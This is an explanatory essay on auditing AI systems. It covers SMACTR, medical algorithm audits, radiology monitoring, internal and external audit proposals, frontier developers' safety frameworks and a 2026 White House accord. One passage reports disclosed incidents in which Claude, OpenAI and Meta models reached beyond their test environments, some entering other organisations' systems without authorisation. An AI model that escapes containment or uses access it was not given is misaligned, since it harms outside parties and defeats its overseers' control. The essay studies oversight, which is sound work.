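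This is far more data than the hip fracture team had, and it's reassuring about DERM's average performance. An audit would instead examine what the patients whose cancers were missed have in common and what happens to them afterwards. The change of algorithm also shows why Liu and colleagues want re-audits. DERM will get further scrutiny even without an audit. According to the Ethox Centre, an ethics research group at Oxford, the body that advises England's health service on treatments recommended provisional use of DERM in May 2025, with three years of monitoring.

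### How radiologists monitor AI

Most hospitals are probably doing something much simpler than a medical algorithmic audit. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten weren't monitoring any AI at the time, because many of their projects were still in early trials. The most common method, used mostly in those trials, was to retrospectively compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand. Only one radiologist described using software to extract the diagnoses from the reports.

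Chow and colleagues mention both SMACTR and the medical algorithmic audit as available frameworks, but they don't report that any of the 16 used either. This is weak evidence that none did, since neither framework was on the published list of interview topics. But the researchers picked radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so the average department is unlikely to be doing more.

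The obstacle that came up most was a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the work unpaid. A method with five stages and a dozen or so documents will struggle in a department that can't find time to compare two sets of results. Some of the other difficulties would affect an audit directly:

- Patients' ethnicity is often poorly recorded, so a hospital may be unable to check whether a tool works equally well for different groups.
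- Some systems have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but busy radiologists often ignore it, and those who use it tend to click when the AI is wrong. The hospital then gets a list of errors but no reliable error rate.
- Some vendors offer little help. One radiologist said that the vendor had suggested no way of monitoring its product.

Most of the radiologists thought vendors and hospitals should share the responsibility, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Professional bodies are starting to give more specific guidance. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to put a named person in charge of monitoring and encourages them to share their audit process. Naming someone may do more for auditing than another framework would, because that person is then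 responsible for the work.

### Uptake outside medicine

SMACTR has also reached people who write general rules for AI, though its influence on them is hard to trace. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, received Raji and colleagues' paper as a submission to its 2021 consultation on a framework for managing AI risks. The submission appears to contain only the paper, with no argument for what NIST should take from it. NIST's framework, published in 2023, gives organisations a vocabulary for mapping and measuring risks but no method for reaching an audit verdict, according to Lupo, Vo and Locke's *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026). So if NIST drew on the paper, it doesn't seem to have adopted the five-stage procedure.

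Lupo and colleagues also rated SMACTR itself and 12 other frameworks for auditing or assuring AI, scoring each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. A framework at level 1 relies on static documents. At level 2, it defines risks, roles or stages, but people still gather the evidence by hand. At level 4, it supports continuous, largely automated checking.

| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
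|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NIST's risk management framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest score among the 13 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Lupo and colleagues' own framework | 4 | 4 | 4 |

SMACTR scored 2 for audit, which looks poor, but none of the 13 scored higher. Its score of 1 for governance is easier to defend as a criticism, because the scale gives higher scores for explicit success thresholds and SMACTR doesn't set any.

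The ratings deserve some scepticism, though. Lupo and colleagues designed the scale, and their own framework scored highest on it. They acknowledge that the design could favour their framework, and say they tried to limit this with strict rules about evidence. They also classify SMACTR inconsistently, grouping it with frameworks that are strong on process in the text and with those that are strong on principles in the table. Above all, the scale measures whether a framework could keep up with large numbers of fast-changing AI agents, not whether it finds faults. The hip fracture audit, in which a radiologist studied ten X-rays, would score badly on automation, but it found something that was hidden in the summary statistics.

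Lupo and colleagues' underlying worry is still reasonable, since a company that changes its system every week can't repeat a slow audit each time. Automated checks could cover the failures auditors already know about, leaving people more time to look for new ones.

Many proposed AI audits are never applied to a real system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that examine how a system's parts and surroundings work together, not just the model. About two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit rather than applying an existing method. Health care was the most common area of application, at about a third, and the sample included both the medical algorithmic audit and the hip fracture study. Nearly three-quarters of the publications took an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to the difficulty outsiders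 have in getting access.

The review does mention audits of named companies. One examined how the drug maker AstraZeneca develops AI, and found that the company's reliance on outside suppliers for data and models limited what anyone could audit. Another examined one product from the hiring platform Pymetrics. Davis and colleagues don't describe either as a SMACTR audit, and the AstraZeneca audit used ethics-based auditing, which Lupo and colleagues treat as a separate framework. Companies may have used SMACTR without publishing the results, since Raji and colleagues expected internal auditors to report mainly to people inside the company.

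## Whether AI companies can audit themselves

When a company keeps its audit findings private, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the audit might catch problems that nobody else could see or is paperwork that protects the company's reputation.

### What insiders can do

If a face-recognition model makes more mistakes on dark-skinned people, an outsider can measure the gap in the finished product. An insider can also test earlier versions of the model to see whether the gap was there from the start, which would point to the training data, or appeared when engineers shrank the model to run on phones, which would need a different remedy.

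Insiders can also act before release, which matters more now than it did in 2020. SMACTR mostly treats harm as beginning when a product reaches the public, but AI models can now do harm while their developers are still testing them, too early for an audit of released products to prevent it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

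Internal auditors are also well placed to change how a company works. If several product teams in a row can't say where their data came from, the auditors can recommend a company-wide rule. Raji and colleagues add that taking part in an audit teaches engineers to think about ethical problems, whatever the audit finds.

Finally, an audit produces records, which Raji and colleagues hoped outside auditors would use. Internal records can matter even when a company never meant to share them, as Boeing's documents did in the congressional investigation of the 737 MAX.

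These are good reasons to give an auditor inside access, but the auditor doesn't have to be an employee. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a process for outsiders that overlaps with much of SMACTR, including interviews with the people who build and use a system. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and report early evidence that it finds problems specific to each system.

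Their definition of a third party is loose. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee from another department could arguably qualify. Still, the trials suggest that a willing organisation can give outsiders much of the access that Raji and colleagues associate with insiders. Giving an outsider access is probably easier than making an employee independent. If the organisation is unwilling, however, an employee may be the only person able to examine the system.

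### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that internal auditors share the company's interests. Raji and colleagues concede this and warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management". They advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and their organisation's, which is a weak safeguard. They argue more convincingly that a fixed procedure makes an audit more credible, because people can check whether the auditors followed it. They cite tax compliance surveys, which found that companies are more willing to respect an audit and pay what they owe if the auditors use an established method. But tax auditors work for the state and can impose penalties, so the method may not fully explain why companies comply.

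It isn't always bad for an auditor to share the company's interests, because companies usually want to avoid scandals and lawsuits. It is a problem when other people bear the cost of a fault. Suppose a fault would do $5 million of harm to users, fixing it would cost $1 million, and the company has a one in ten chance of having to pay for the harm. Leaving the fault alone has an expected cost to the company of $500,000, so an auditor who thinks only of the company would advise against the fix. If outside scrutiny raised that chance to one in four, the expected cost would be $1.25 million and the same auditor would recommend the fix. On this view, internal audits work better when there is also outside scrutiny.

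Another objection is that the company writes the standard it is audited against. The reply is that an audit against a company's own principles at least requires an employee to check whether it keeps its public promises, which was a reasonable place to start in 2020. But such an audit also gives companies a reason to promise little, and it doesn't stop them from changing their promises.

Critics can also object that nothing obliges the company to publish the findings or act on them. SMACTR sets no standard a system must meet before release, so leaders can read a bad report and launch anyway. The best reply is that a written warning makes launching riskier, because a court or regulator might later obtain it. But that risk also gives the company a reason to keep its auditors from writing things down. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper led by Raji, notes that companies can use nondisclosure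 agreements to hide outside auditors' findings too.

### Google's record

Most of SMACTR's authors worked at Google, so the company's later conduct is a natural test of these objections. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions, such as being told who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

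Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff she had resigned. Dean said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

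Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity at Google and about its treatment of Gebru. According to press reports at the time, she had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

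The two sides' accounts conflict, but even by Google's account, the company decided whether employees could put their names to a critical paper and how quickly its author left. Internal auditors depend on their employer in the same way, so an auditor who had watched this happen might soften a report without being asked, which would be very hard to detect. Neither dispute was about a product audit, so they don't show that SMACTR fails or that Google used it.

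Mitchell's case also raises doubt about whether outsiders will be able to use an audit's records. If Google's account is correct, it had ordinary security reasons to act, since most companies forbid staff to take confidential files. Those same rules would stop an auditor from showing outsiders the evidence, so the records help outsiders only if the company releases them or the law requires it to.

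The objection about standards fits Google's record more closely. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced the change for Google, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Mitchell, by then at another AI company, told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of people in AI ethics and that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

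SMACTR takes a company's principles as given, so it can't prevent an audit's result from changing when the company changes those principles. In the scoping stage, reviewers ask whether a project fits the principles. If Google had used SMACTR to review a weapon-targeting system in January 2025, the project should have failed at this stage. In March, the same auditors might have passed the same design, because Google had removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February.

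A company may have good reasons to update a seven-year-old document, and the revision may not have changed the result of any real audit. But a company could make such changes easier to judge by recording which version each audit used and publishing its reasons for every revision.

### Outside auditors and auditors who report to the board

Raji's later work puts more weight on outsiders. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them. They then anonymously surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 industry leaders. They warn that without clear standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has been audited, and that such claims could even make harm worse.

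The study isn't a test of which audits find the most faults. Its main value for this dispute is its recommendations, which address much of what SMACTR leaves to the company:

- Owners and operators of AI systems should have to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
- The law should require them to disclose key parts of the findings for peer review.
- Audits should consider real-world harm, with a standard way to report incidents and respond to them.
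- The people most likely to be harmed should take part directly.
- Someone should evaluate the auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want organisations to notify people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.

*Outsider Oversight* explains why hiring an outside firm isn't enough. It cites past audits in other fields where companies compromised their auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. Other auditors struggled to get access or had only vague standards to apply. The paper also criticises the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee's suggestion that internal audits could be better than regulation.

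This is mostly a change of emphasis since 2020, because the SMACTR paper already described internal audits as a complement to external accountability. The later proposals would replace one part of SMACTR, the company's own principles, with a standard set outside the company. Much of the framework would still be useful, since a complete design history file would help an outside auditor.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) approaches the problem from corporate governance. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Schuett uses "internal audit" more narrowly than Raji and colleagues do, to mean a permanent team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and checks whether the company manages its risks well.

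The proposal follows the Three Lines Model, which is common in finance. The first line builds the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line supports and challenges the first, for example through a compliance team. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board how far to trust the other two. Boards need this because their non-executive members work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may say what the board wants to hear.

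Schuett gives several examples of what the team could do. Developers often test their own models for dangerous capabilities and may play down worrying results, so the auditors could sit in when staff discuss those results. Some companies have promised to pause development if their safety measures are inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the auditors could attend meetings and read documents to see whether staff take the promise seriously. The team could also protect whistleblowers by giving them someone to talk to outside the management chain.

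Research in other industries links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is mostly correlational, so well-run companies may just be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice.

Reporting to the board also helps only if the board can act. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. After protests inside and outside the company, Altman returned and some board members resigned. Schuett cites the episode as a warning about poorly informed boards, but admits that nobody can tell what an internal audit team would have changed. Better information might have helped the board make its case,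 but it wouldn't have changed how much staff and investors wanted Altman back.

SMACTR and the internal audit team Schuett proposes would complement each other. SMACTR is a method for examining one system, but it doesn't specify whom the auditors should answer to if executives ignore them. Schuett's team would report directly to the board, and could use SMACTR on a particular model or check whether product teams had used it properly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical questions such as how much technical access the auditors need, how often they should audit, and whether to use employees or contractors.

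### What frontier developers have promised

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the documents in which 12 frontier AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with supporting quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

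On internal audit, Microsoft scored 50%, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10%. The other seven companies scored zero, so the average was 10%. Overall scores were also low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, but their median was 18%, compared with zero for internal audit.

A company that scored zero may still check its own models. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which they acknowledge may not reflect what companies do. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The criterion is closer to Schuett's kind of internal audit than to Raji and colleagues'. Google could in principle run SMACTR on every product without mentioning it in a document about catastrophic risk.

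The scores also apply to the versions that companies had published by 2025, and later revisions could deserve higher or lower scores. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Critics made a similar complaint about Google's principles.

The law now gives some of these documents more force than AI principles had in 2020. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. These requirements partly answer the objection that nothing obliges a company to keep its promises. But they also make vague promises safer for companies than precise ones. Stelling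 and colleagues already found many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in companies' descriptions of important actions, such as pausing development.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have since made a more specific promise about auditing. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

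- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and receives their reports.

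The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), they promised to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may not have much to audit against at first.

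| | SMACTR | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | One system and its development | The company's safety controls |
| Standard | The company's AI principles | Minimum internal standards, still to come |
| Main concerns | Whatever the principles cover, such as fairness and privacy | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models entering systems unexpectedly |
| Who checks | Employees | Employees, an external auditor and a board committee |
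| Timing | During development, before release | During training and deployment |

The accord is much closer to Schuett's proposal than to SMACTR. It adds an outside check and a route to the board, both of which SMACTR lacks. But it is only two pages long and can't replace an audit method. Mascellino's summary mentions neither a social impact assessment nor a role for the people a system might harm. A company could meet the reported terms and still release a smile detector that works badly for dark-skinned customers. The new internal teams could use SMACTR to fill some of these gaps if they replaced the broad principles with specific requirements.

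The external auditors may also be less independent than the name suggests. Costanza-Chock and colleagues distinguish auditors whom a company hires from outsiders who have no contract with it. The AI Now Institute finds this distinction helpful because the two groups face different incentives. Schuett notes that if a contract makes an auditor internal, then METR, a research organisation that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would be an internal auditor. That seems too strict, since METR's staff don't work for either company. But the companies will choose their own auditors under the accord, the arrangement that *Outsider Oversight* warns about.

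The accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" among the accord's terms. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, an auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the board, but no agency can use the accord to keep the model off the market the way an aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft.
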